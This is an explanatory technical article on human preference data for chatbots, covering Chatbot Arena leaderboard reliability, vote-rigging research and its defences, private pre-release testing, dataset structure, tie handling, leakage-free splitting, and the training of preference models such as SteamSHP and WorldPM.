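Leading models often have nearly equal scores. In late November 2026, the models ranked seventh to tenth on Arena's text leaderboard were only two points apart, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A model with a two-point lead is expected to win 50.3% of decided contests, so a few votes can reverse the order.

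In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) measured how few votes would have to change to put a different model in first place. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, reversing three carefully chosen votes or deleting five was enough. In a set of 3,355 judgements from a more controlled study, it took 46 reversals.

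These are worst cases because Oyarhoseini and colleagues calculated which votes mattered most. Random changes barely affected the overall ranking. Across their datasets, giving the new leader a lead larger than the error margins took about 13 times as many changes as just putting it first. The result is a good reason to treat near-equal scores as ties, but it doesn't mean a few careless visitors can overturn a clear lead.

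Someone with a stake in the ranking could also vote dishonestly. This requires knowing which model wrote which answer, and hiding the names is weak protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple text analysis could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time. In the paper's offline simulation, which used past votes, moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 dishonest votes, and six of the eight possible moves took fewer than 1,000. The attacker would also have to start at least 10,000 conversations, because the chosen model appears in only a small share of battles.

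In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can slightly change a model's rank by voting on two other models, because the site calculates all the scores together. In their simulations, hundreds of dishonest votes could improve a model's ranking. Both teams warned Chatbot Arena's operators in 2024, months before publishing. The operators were not aware of any real attempts at the time.

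The two teams tested or assessed several defences:

- Logins and daily limits force an attacker to use many accounts. Logins may also put off honest visitors or change how they behave.
- A CAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from programs, makes each vote more expensive to fake.
- Statistical checks can catch people whose votes look unusual, but an attacker who votes normally often enough can escape them.
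- Publishing slightly inaccurate scores makes it harder for an attacker to imitate ordinary voters. It also makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.
- Suspending people who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple form of cheating, but other forms avoided the check.

Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that went strongly against past results. Even with a strict version of this filter, the most effective attacks raised a model's rank by six or seven places. The filter would be particularly harmful in a preference dataset. If one model normally beats another 75% of the time, discarding every vote for the weaker one would make people look unanimous. A preference model trained on the remaining votes could not learn how divided people are.

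By May 2025 LMArena had bot protection, an automatic check on every chat and vote, and a daily limit on votes from each internet address. It also delayed leaderboard updates so that staff could look for problems. These measures make cheating slower and more expensive, but no public test shows how much cheating gets past them. Dishonest votes are a smaller danger to a large training set than to a ranking, since a thousand of them would be only 0.7% of the July 2025 release.

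### Private testing before release

A company can raise its ranking without fake votes if it can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million battles and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. They found no private tests by academic laboratories, and concluded that only some developers knew the option existed.

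When the best of several scores is chosen, it reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose a company submits several identical copies of a model, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of $\sigma$. On average, the highest score will be too high by about $0.56\sigma$ with two copies, $1.54\sigma$ with ten and $2\sigma$ with 27. An error margin of plus or minus 20 points implies a $\sigma$ of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

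Singh and colleagues checked this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. As Arena pointed out in its reply, these differences are within or close to the error margins. The problem remains, because a company that can choose between two scores will publish the higher one even if the difference is due to chance.

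The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that these simulated figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Its own analysis found that 50 tests with 3,000 votes gave a gain of about 11 points, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone, since 3,000 votes give a fairly small margin of error.

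But new votes don't remove a real difference between versions. Arena regards this as a benefit, because a good test should help a company find its best model. However, the version that Arena's visitors like best may not be the best for other purposes. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also added the publicly released version to the site for comparison.

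Arena also denied favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Both sides have an interest in the argument, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena now earns money from evaluating models.

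Arena has since adopted part of what the critics wanted. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it began to mark a score as "preliminary" if the model had first appeared anonymously. The label stays until enough people have voted after the public release. This deals with most of the effect of luck on the score. Singh and colleagues had also asked for a limit on private versions, for example three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. The April 2026 policy includes neither, and developers can still test several versions and see the results in private.

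### Unequal access to the votes

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the arena's data, with 20.4% going to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. A company that runs its own model for the arena sees every prompt the site sends to that model, so its share depends on how many models it has there and how often they appear. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of battles, while the highest daily figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%.

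The site stops collecting data on models it removes. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that the site had effectively retired, though it had officially listed only 47. Most of the unlisted ones were models that anyone could download. They argue that these removals also make the ratings less reliable, because models that were never on the site together can be compared only through other models.

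Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies tend to make them. It also disputed the 8.8% share of open models given in an early version of the paper, and put the share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one counts only fully open-source models and leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights people can download but which are not fully open. Singh and colleagues' later figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

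Access matters because the data can be used to train models as well as rank them. Arena's policy allows it to share conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. Outside researchers depend on what it chooses to publish. In 2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind its leaderboard, but only some of the prompts and answers. By then it had collected more than three million votes, over 20 times the number of conversations in the July 2025 release.

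## Structuring the records and splitting the data

A builder can't find out what else readers saw or did after they have voted, so the fields stored with each vote limit what anyone can check later. Datasets also differ in what counts as one record. In SHP, a record is a finished preference pair, and in Arena's July 2025 release it is one vote on two conversations. In OpenAssistant, a record is a single message, so users have to assemble the pairs themselves.

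| | SHP | Arena, July 2025 | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | `history`, `human_ref_A`, `human_ref_B` | `conversation_a`, `conversation_b`, `full_conversation` | `text`, `role` |
| Judgement | `labels` | `winner` | `rank` |
| Strength of the judgement | `score_A`, `score_B`, `score_ratio` | None | Ratings in `labels` |
| Time or order | `created_at_utc_A`, `created_at_utc_B`, `seconds_difference` | `evaluation_order` | `created_date` |
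| Links between records | `post_id`, `c_root_id_A`, `c_root_id_B` | `evaluation_session_id` | `message_tree_id`, `parent_id` |
| Author | None | `model_a`, `model_b` | `user_id`, `synthetic`, `model_name` |
| Other | `domain`, `upvote_ratio` | `conv_metadata`, `category_tag`, `is_code` | `lang`, `review_count` |

In each of OpenAssistant's trees, the first prompt is the root, and the `parent_id` of every later message is the ID of the message it replies to. Assistant messages with the same parent are alternative answers, and `rank` gives their order. OpenAssistant publishes the trees both as nested files and as a flat table that users can turn back into trees. A tree stores each message once, whereas SHP repeats a comment's full text in every pair that contains it. The `labels` field holds the preference in SHP but a set of ratings, such as quality and humour, in OpenAssistant, which matters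 to anyone combining the two datasets.

The French arena compar:IA publishes three linked tables. By mid-2026 it had about 410,000 conversations, 149,000 votes on whole conversations and 93,000 reactions to individual messages. The votes table covers only conversations in which the visitor didn't react to individual messages, so a developer who downloads it alone misses the visitors who gave the most detailed feedback.

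### What each field makes possible

| Missing field | What becomes impossible |
|---|---|
| Posting times | Checking whether earlier comments had an advantage |
| Raw scores | Setting a minimum score or a minimum lead |
| Post or tree ID | Keeping a whole thread together when splitting the data |
| Session ID | Keeping only one vote from each visit |
| Voter ID | Finding people who vote again on another visit |
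| Vote order within a session | Separating first votes from follow-ups |
| Position on the screen | Estimating the advantage of being on the left |
| Model names | Ranking chatbots, or finding answers whose licence forbids training |
| Community | Testing whether different groups prefer different answers |

Some fields only save users the work of computing them from other data. In SHP, `score_ratio` and `seconds_difference` can be calculated from the scores and times. In Arena's data, `conv_metadata` holds the counts of tokens and formatting marks needed for style control, which anyone with the conversations could recount.

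Tags that a model assigns are harder to reproduce. LMArena reported a large fall in the share of prompts tagged as containing specific instructions, but most of the fall came from switching to a stricter tagging model. Someone using the data who didn't know about the switch could think that visitors had changed what they asked.

SHP gives only the net score for each comment, without separate counts of upvotes and downvotes. A comment with 340 points may have 339 upvotes and no downvotes, or 1,339 upvotes and 1,000 downvotes. The `upvote_ratio` field can't be used to recover these counts because it describes the votes on the post rather than the comments.

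A session ID can identify repeat votes only within one visit. The 33,000 conversations from 2023 in LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations* came with an anonymised user ID and a timestamp, so researchers could follow one person across visits. LMArena's description of the 2025 release lists a session ID but no user ID. Leaving out the user ID protects visitors, because someone's prompts over several months may identify them even without a name, but it also prevents outside researchers from limiting how many votes each person contributes.

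### Turning rankings into pairs, and pairs into single examples

A ranking of four responses gives six pairs. These pairs are not independent judgements, because one person ranked all four responses at once and each response appears in three pairs.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the preference model overfitted after a single pass, learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this. The researchers also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so a prompt with nine responses didn't count more than one with four. Anyone who converts rankings to pairs should therefore give the pairs from each ranking a shared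 ID.

Merging several people's rankings into one order hides how many of them agreed on each preference. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, list a setting that required three rankings for each set of replies, but the `rank` field contains only the merged order. A preference that all three people shared therefore looks the same as one that only two of them held. The difference between two replies' quality ratings is a rough substitute for the missing vote margin.

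Some training methods need single examples marked good or bad instead of pairs. Splitting pairs into single examples loses information, because each label depended on which other comment was in the pair. In the invented thread from the section on forum votes, SHP's rule produced three pairs: 55 over 40, 55 over 12 and 18 over 12. Splitting them marks the 55-point and 18-point comments as good and the 40-point and 12-point comments as bad, although no pair compared the 18-point comment with the 40-point one.

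### Dropping, splitting or keeping ties

Ties are too common to ignore, making up roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in three Chatbot Arena datasets (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, 2025). *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) describes three simple ways to handle ties, as well as the option of modelling them separately.

| Treatment | Result for A | What it loses |
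|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 45 of 70 wins, or 64% | Evidence that many people saw no clear difference |
| Give each side half a win | 60 of 100 wins, or 60% | The distinction between indifference and disagreement |
| Give each side a full win | 75 of 130 wins, or 58% | The same distinction, and each tie counts twice |
| Keep a third outcome | 45% wins, 30% ties, 25% losses | Nothing, but the Bradley–Terry formula no longer fits |

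The statistician Roger Davidson extended the formula in 1970 to include ties:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + \nu\, e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + \nu\, e^{(r_A + r_B)/2}}$$

The parameter $\nu$ controls how common ties are, and setting it to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. If $\nu$ is 1 and the scores are equal, a win, a tie and a loss each have probability 1/3. If $\nu$ is 1 and A's score is 1 point higher, A wins about 51% of the time, ties 31% and loses 19%. A wins 73% of the votes that aren't ties, the same as in the Bradley–Terry model.

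An older model by Rao and Kupper treats a tie as a lead too small to notice. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that this threshold also changes the split among decided contests. If a tie at equal scores is again as likely as a win for a given side, a 1-point lead wins 79% of decided contests instead of 73%. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both models to DPO, so a developer can train a generator on ties too.

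A formula designed for ties doesn't always fit better than the simple treatments. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model* found that Davidson's formula fitted its data clearly worse, which surprised the researchers, but that data came from comparisons of machine-learning algorithms, not from people's opinions of text.

To test what ties in arena votes mean, Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the models' current ratings. Skipping the rating update after each tie made the predictions 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the results to predict still included ties. Skipping the update for the same number of random votes made almost no difference. Ties were about 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated very easy and 35% more likely on those it rated highly objective. The gap between the two models'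 ratings had little effect on how likely a tie was.

This is a good reason not to treat a tie as proof that two chatbots are equally capable, but a weaker reason to drop ties when training a preference model. A preference model scores texts rather than chatbots, and it should give two answers to an easy question the same score if both are correct and clear.

Arena's `winner` field also separates "tie" from "both bad", but converting the data can lose the "both bad" label. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and "both bad" as 0. Anyone who reads every 0 as a win for the other model will count wins for answers that visitors rejected. Storing all four original outcomes avoids this and lets each user choose how to convert them.

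### Splitting by post

Developers normally divide a dataset into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for measuring the finished model. Stanford divided each subreddit's post IDs in the proportions 90%, 5% and 5%, and put all the pairs from a post in the same set. The sets contain 348,718 pairs (90.4%), 18,436 pairs (4.8%) and 18,409 pairs (4.8%), which differs slightly from the split of posts because some posts have many more pairs than others. Some subreddits have very small test sets. For example, r/askcarguys has only 117 test pairs, so a measured accuracy of 72% has an error margin of at least 8 percentage points.

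Dividing the pairs at random would put test comments in the training data, which is a form of *data leakage*. Suppose a popular thread has six comments whose scores, in order of posting, are 20, 35, 50, 80, 120 and 200. Each comment scored higher than all the earlier ones, so all 15 possible pairs qualify under SHP's rule.

Suppose a random split puts only one of these pairs, 120 over 35, in the test set. In the 14 training pairs, the 120-point comment wins three times and loses once, while the 35-point comment wins once and loses three times. A model can get the test pair right by memorizing which comment usually won, without learning anything about good answers. Almost any random split has this problem. If 10% of pairs are held out at random, the chance that all four of a test comment's other pairs are also held out is only about 1 in 10,000. Splitting by post keeps all 15 pairs in the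 same set.

Kirin (2026) measured how much leakage can inflate accuracy in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*. Kirin trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activity to detect which of two replies in Anthropic's HH dataset people preferred. In the first version of the work, each pair supplied two mirror-image rows, and a random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The classifier scored 84.5%. Keeping both rows from each pair in the same set and correcting how the text was cut lowered the score to about 61%.

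Kirin's second classifier used pairs separated into single good and bad replies, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. The classifier tended to recognise the shared conversation and give the test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong. It scored 21.75%, far worse than guessing, and the first version presented this as a finding about how models represent preferences. Kirin now recommends counting the pairs that are divided between the training and test sets, which should be zero. For a forum dataset, the equivalent check is to count the posts that appear in both sets.

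Arena data should instead be split by session, with all of a session's votes kept on the same side, because follow-up votes repeat earlier parts of the conversation. OpenAI went further and split its InstructGPT prompts by user ID, so that no user's prompts appeared in both training and testing. Arena's 2025 release can't be split this way because it has no user IDs.

### Duplicates, label order and caps

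Splitting by post ID can still put the same question in more than one set if two people ask it in separate posts. SHP probably contains such near-copies, because Stanford found many of its posts by searching for posts similar to popular ones. Singh and colleagues found that prompts on Chatbot Arena also often repeat, both within a month and from one month to the next. A builder can group similar prompts, then assign each group to one set. OpenAI used a simple version of this, removing prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt.

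Records can also duplicate prompts from the benchmarks used to test the model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. Searching for shorter runs finds more copies but also more coincidental matches. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a search for runs of eight words found questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark in the UltraFeedback training dataset.

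The Skywork team also removed duplicates, which it defined as records whose conversation, chosen response and rejected response all matched another record's. That works for merging overlapping datasets, but it can erase real votes. If ten people compare the same two answers and split 9 to 1, removing duplicates leaves one record on each side, which turns a clear preference into an even split. When several people have judged the same pair, matching vote IDs instead of text avoids this problem.

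Stanford randomised which comment in each SHP pair is A and which is B, so about half of the labels are 1 and half are 0. If the preferred comment always came first, a model that reads both texts together could learn to answer "A" every time. A preference model that scores each text separately can't learn this shortcut.

Randomising the order of replies in the training data doesn't always remove position bias. Another of Kirin's models was trained this way but still favoured whichever reply came first. Its accuracy was 94.9% when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% when it came second. Averaging its scores over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%. An arena builder who shuffles the answers should also record which side of the screen each one originally appeared on, since the correction for left-hand bias depends on it.

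A thread with six comments can yield 15 pairs, and Stanford's suggested limit of five pairs per post would discard ten of them. Giving each pair a weight of 1/15 keeps them all and gives the thread the same total weight as a single pair, much as OpenAI did with its rankings.

Prolific contributors can dominate a dataset just as large threads can. OpenAI kept at most 200 prompts from each user. A small number of volunteers supplied a large share of OpenAssistant's data, and the `user_id` field lets a developer limit how many messages to keep from each person. The field doesn't identify who ranked the messages, so the developer can't limit any one ranker's influence on the preferences.

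### What the documentation must state

Good documentation lets a stranger rebuild the labels from the votes and judge what they mean. It should state:

- who voted and what they could see at the time
- how the builder converted votes to labels, including ties
- what the builder removed, and how many records each step removed
- how the builder split the data, with the IDs in each set
- which model assigned any automatic tags
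- which period the data cover and which uses they don't suit

Headline counts also need explaining. Of OpenAssistant's 66,497 conversations, 52,159 are a single prompt with no reply. Kilcher and colleagues count only 10,968 as complete and recommend that set for most purposes. In their survey of the volunteers, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Developers can use these figures to judge whose preferences the rankings are likely to reflect.

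Removing records from a dataset can limit what researchers can study with it. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's public data often leaves out duplicates, suspicious votes and battles involving private models. A researcher studying cheating would therefore lack the most likely cases, because the operator had already removed them.

Stanford's documentation for SHP is a good model in most respects. It warns that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries, and that the data are unsuitable for teaching a model to avoid harm because they don't include enough toxic text. But it contains the reversed timing rule. Builders can catch such mistakes by publishing a short script that applies the written rules to the scores and times and checks that every label matches.

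## Training a preference model on the pairs

Developers usually build a preference model from an existing language model, because judging an answer requires understanding it and preference pairs alone are too few to teach a program English. The basic procedure has changed little since 2021:

1. Take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer. As *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* explains, the original layer produces about 50,000 numbers, one for each token that could come next. The new layer produces a single number, the score.
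2. Join the prompt to the chosen response, run the model over the text and read the score at the last token. Do the same with the rejected response, using the same model.
3. Put the difference between the two scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and average the loss over a batch of pairs.
4. Adjust the model's weights slightly to lower that average.
5. Repeat with new batches until the model has seen every pair once, then measure its accuracy on held-out pairs.

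The model processes each response separately, so it can later score a single text on its own. Ranking ten responses takes ten runs, whereas comparing every possible pair would take 45.

The loss also determines how much each pair changes the model. If $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the labelled outcome, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial r_{\text{chosen}}} = -(1-p) \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial r_{\text{rejected}}} = 1-p$$

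Training therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal force. If the model scores the enzyme reply 3 points above the dye reply, $p$ is 0.95 and the force is 0.05. If it scores the enzyme reply 3 points below, the force is 0.95. Pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label therefore dominate the training, including pairs with bad labels.

The score comes from the last token because a language model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's internal state can reflect the whole answer. Developers can also average the internal states of all the tokens, and *AdaJudge* (2026) uses both methods as baselines. Askell and colleagues improved accuracy by adding a special token to mark the end of each text. Without the marker, the model has no clear signal that the text is complete, and another word or two could reverse the meaning of a statement.

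### Stanford's advice for training on SHP

Stanford advises SHP's users to keep each input within the model's token limit, which was usually 512 tokens in early 2023. When its researchers trained FLAN-T5 on longer inputs, the loss did not converge. If a record is too long, they recommend shortening the post as much as necessary, leaving the comments intact, and skipping the record if it still doesn't fit.

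Stanford doesn't explain why the comments should stay whole, but a good reason is that shortening a comment changes the text that people voted on. If a comment won because of a warning in its last paragraph, cutting that paragraph removes the reason for the label. Shortening the post removes the same context from both comments, since both answer it.

Suppose a post has 400 tokens and the comments have 150 and 120. Stanford's model takes all three as one input of up to 512 tokens, so the developer has to cut about 160 tokens from the post. Software that drops everything after token 512 would keep the whole post and delete the second comment.

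This limit matters less now because the models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* accept 16,000 tokens, and SHP's longest record has about 10,100. But anyone using a model with a shorter limit still has to decide what to cut.

Stanford also recommends making few passes over the data and limiting the number of pairs per post, because the same comment can appear in many pairs and the model can start to memorise which comments won. If a post has ten comments and all 45 possible pairs qualify, each comment appears nine times in a single pass. With a limit of five pairs, each comment appears once on average.

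More passes can help when the examples overlap less. Askell and colleagues trained for four passes on small sets of ethical questions because this improved the results. A developer can choose the number of passes by stopping when the validation loss begins to rise.

Finally, it is best to test a model on the communities that supplied its training data, because what it learns transfers poorly between unrelated subreddits. Votes on cooking posts don't train a model to distinguish a plausible diagnosis of an engine fault from a useless one. Training on all 18 subreddits together avoids most of this problem for those subreddits, but the model's performance on others remains unknown.

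### SteamSHP, an early model trained on forum votes

Stanford released two preference models called SteamSHP in 2023. The larger one, with 3 billion parameters, predicted 72.8% of test pairs correctly, and Stanford reports that its accuracy ranged from about 65% to 80% across individual subreddits. The smaller one, with 780 million parameters, reached 72.0%, so nearly four times as many parameters added less than one percentage point.

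Both models were trained on SHP and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset. According to Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, the smaller model used only 125,000 of the 392,000 available training examples. Its developers kept SHP pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, took at most five pairs from each post and dropped records they couldn't shorten to 500 tokens.

Unlike the usual preference model, SteamSHP reads both responses at once and answers "A" or "B". In one of Stanford NLP's examples, someone has received 50 pounds of limes instead of 5. The smaller SteamSHP model picks the reply "Lime marmalade lol" over one that suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities.

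To score a single response, a developer puts it in position A, leaves B almost empty and reads the probability of "A". The freezing reply gets 0.86. Nearly all replies score between 0.8 and 1.0 because almost any reply beats an empty one, but the order of the scores is still informative. Choosing between two replies by comparing their separate scores lowers the smaller model's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

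The smaller model's best subreddit result was 82.3% in r/asksocialscience, which has at most 188 test pairs, so the error margin is at least 5 points. Its worst was 66.6% in r/askbaking, which has up to 1,544 pairs, so that figure is more reliable. Both models' averages exclude pairs that were too long, about a tenth of the test data.

### Forum votes as a preliminary stage

Labels that measure what a chatbot's developer wants are scarce. Askell and colleagues therefore first trained their preference model on pairs from forum votes, which are plentiful but don't quite measure this. They called this stage preference model pre-training, and followed it with fine-tuning on a much smaller set of pairs from their target task.

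Askell and colleagues used 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia pairs, which don't come from votes, they looked for edits that reversed suspected vandalism and labelled the restored text as better. Most of these pairs should be easy to judge, but they cover faults that forum voters rarely see, such as a deliberate falsehood in an otherwise sound article.

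The researchers trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters for one pass over this data, then fine-tuned them on article summaries, common-sense completions and ethical judgements. With 500 pairs from the new task, the first round of training clearly helped models above about 1 billion parameters but made no difference to smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, though less.

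Askell and colleagues got better results from simple good-or-bad examples than from ranked pairs. They made these examples by adding a tag to each text, which turns one ranked pair into two tagged ones. For the raspberry thread, the conversion would give:

| Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|
| The enzyme reply, tagged "good" | The enzyme reply, tagged "bad" |
| The dye reply, tagged "bad" | The dye reply, tagged "good" |

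Each new pair contains the same text with two tags, so the model learns whether the text deserves the tag "good" without placing it on a detailed scale. The advantage over ranked pairs was about 5 percentage points after tuning on 500 pairs from the new task, but only about 2 points after tuning on 5,000. Both figures are averages, and results varied a lot between tasks.

Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on a detailed ranking has to unlearn it before it can learn a new one. To test this, they gave 676 two-letter symbols an arbitrary order, trained models on versions scrambled to different degrees, and then tuned each model on the original order. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples the model needed during tuning, and past a certain point it did worse than a model with no preliminary training. A model that had first learned only which symbols were in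 the top half did about as well as one that had learned a moderately scrambled order.

This supports their explanation, though symbols are much simpler than forum answers. It also suggests keeping the full ranking when the final task is to predict votes on the same forum, because the model then has little to unlearn and tagging would throw away useful detail.

The preliminary stage worked properly only with a second loss, which trained the model to predict the words of the better text:

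$$\text{total loss} = \text{preference loss} + \text{language-modelling loss}$$

Using only the preference loss in the preliminary stage helped when the new task had very few examples, but with more examples the model did worse than one that had skipped the stage. Using only the language-modelling loss made little difference. Askell and colleagues think a model trained only on preferences learns shortcuts such as length and common words, and that training it to predict the text as well keeps it focused on the language.

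On the common-sense completions, where a machine wrote every wrong answer, pairing a human Reddit comment with a machine-written one worked considerably better than pairing two human comments. It worked somewhat better on the summaries, and the results were mixed on the ethical judgements, which contain only human writing.

### WorldPM and the effect of more votes

Askell and colleagues showed that training on forum votes first could help a model, but they did not show what happens as the number of votes grows. Wang and colleagues studied this with WorldPM, training models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs.

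WorldPM used only the ordinary pair loss and went through the data once, in 1,536 steps of about 10,000 pairs each. The paper says it followed Anthropic's finding in favour of binary preferences, but it compared two answers directly, which Askell and colleagues called ranked training. WorldPM therefore doesn't test the tagging method at a larger scale.

Wang and colleagues tested unusually large batches, from 2,500 to 40,000 pairs, and found that larger ones worked better. But every run had 256 steps, so the model with the largest batches trained on about 10 million pairs and the one with the smallest on 640,000. The improvement may have come from the extra data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that raising the batch size from 256 to 10,240 didn't change the final result but reduced computation by about 35%. A small team can therefore use small batches without expecting a worse model.

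Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, made little difference between 0.000001 and 0.00001.

Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on 12 test sets during training. The extra votes helped more on some test sets than others, depending on what each one measured.

| What the test measures | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting flawed answers (3 sets) | Improved steadily | Improved steadily | Improved steadily |
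| Recognising correct answers (6 sets) | No improvement on any set | Weak improvement on two, worse on some of the hardest | Improved on all six |
| Agreeing with subjective ratings (3 sets) | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The flawed answers contained planted factual errors, went off topic or left something out. The loss on these sets followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same proportion. It was still falling at 15 million pairs, so more votes would probably help.

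Recognising a correct answer in mathematics, code or science depends more on the size of the model. The 7-billion-parameter model got worse at judging hard science questions and some code as training continued. A vote records which of two proofs readers preferred, but a model that can't follow either proof can only judge them by how they look. The 72-billion-parameter model apparently learned something about correctness from the same votes.

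The subjective sets measured agreement with Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators and GPT-4. Performance on them stopped improving after about 3 million pairs, and the loss rose on some of them. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one. Overconfidence can raise the loss without making the predictions less accurate, but it doesn't seem to fully explain these results. After Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores and corrected for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion one, but extra training data still didn't help.

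People disagree about what they like, which limits how well any model can predict a single vote. Stack Exchange voters and arena visitors may also want different things, so a model can get better at predicting one group's votes without getting better at predicting the other's. Collecting 15 million forum pairs instead of 3 million would be a waste for a team that mainly wants to predict arena votes.

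Wang and colleagues also report a sudden drop in the largest model's training loss after about 12.6 million pairs, which they call a "moment of epiphany". They suggest the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. They describe the drop in only one run, so it is too early to plan a training schedule around it.

### Removing votes that another model disputes

Forum votes contain many mistakes, and Wang and colleagues first tried to remove them with an existing reward model. They dropped every pair in which that model scored the rejected answer higher. Filtering raised the RewardBench score of a model trained on the Quora pairs from 69.0 to 85.4, but for Stack Exchange it raised the score only from 84.4 to 84.9.

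A model trained on the most strongly disputed of the discarded Stack Exchange pairs scored 15.8 on RewardBench, far below the 50 or so expected if the labels were random noise. Reversing its choices would give 84.2, about the same score as a model trained on the pairs that the filter kept.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the filter doesn't simply remove errors but also passes the old model's standards on to the new one. This is convincing, because the filter selects pairs using the old model's scores. The filter may still be useful if the developer wants high benchmark scores. But if the dataset is meant to record what a community prefers, the filter removes exactly the cases where the community and the model differ.

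### Tuning WorldPM on labelled pairs

WorldPM is mainly useful in practice as a starting point for further tuning. Wang and colleagues tuned models on three datasets, starting either from WorldPM or from the same language model before it was trained on forum votes. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 pairs, UltraFeedback supplied about 100,000, and a mixture from the RLHFlow project has about 800,000.

They report gains as relative percentages, which look larger than the change in accuracy. On one set of code questions, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 69.3%, which they list as a 14% gain. The next table shows the average change in percentage points across their 18 accuracy tests, with their correction for length and formatting.

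| Pairs used for tuning | Average gain, 7 billion | Tests that got worse | Average gain, 72 billion | Tests that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2.6 | 3 of 18 | 3.3 | 1 of 18 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 4 of 18 | 1.4 | 5 of 18 |
| 800,000 | 1.3 | 1 of 18 | 0.3 | 7 of 18 |

Forum votes helped most when labelled pairs were scarce. With 800,000 labelled pairs, the larger model's average accuracy barely rose, and its accuracy fell on more than a third of the tests. Each table cell gives that model's accuracy without WorldPM and then with it.

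| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Planted flaws (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
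| Misleading chat answers (RewardBench) | 84.9 → 87.3 | 84.5 → 83.0 | 84.2 → 84.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

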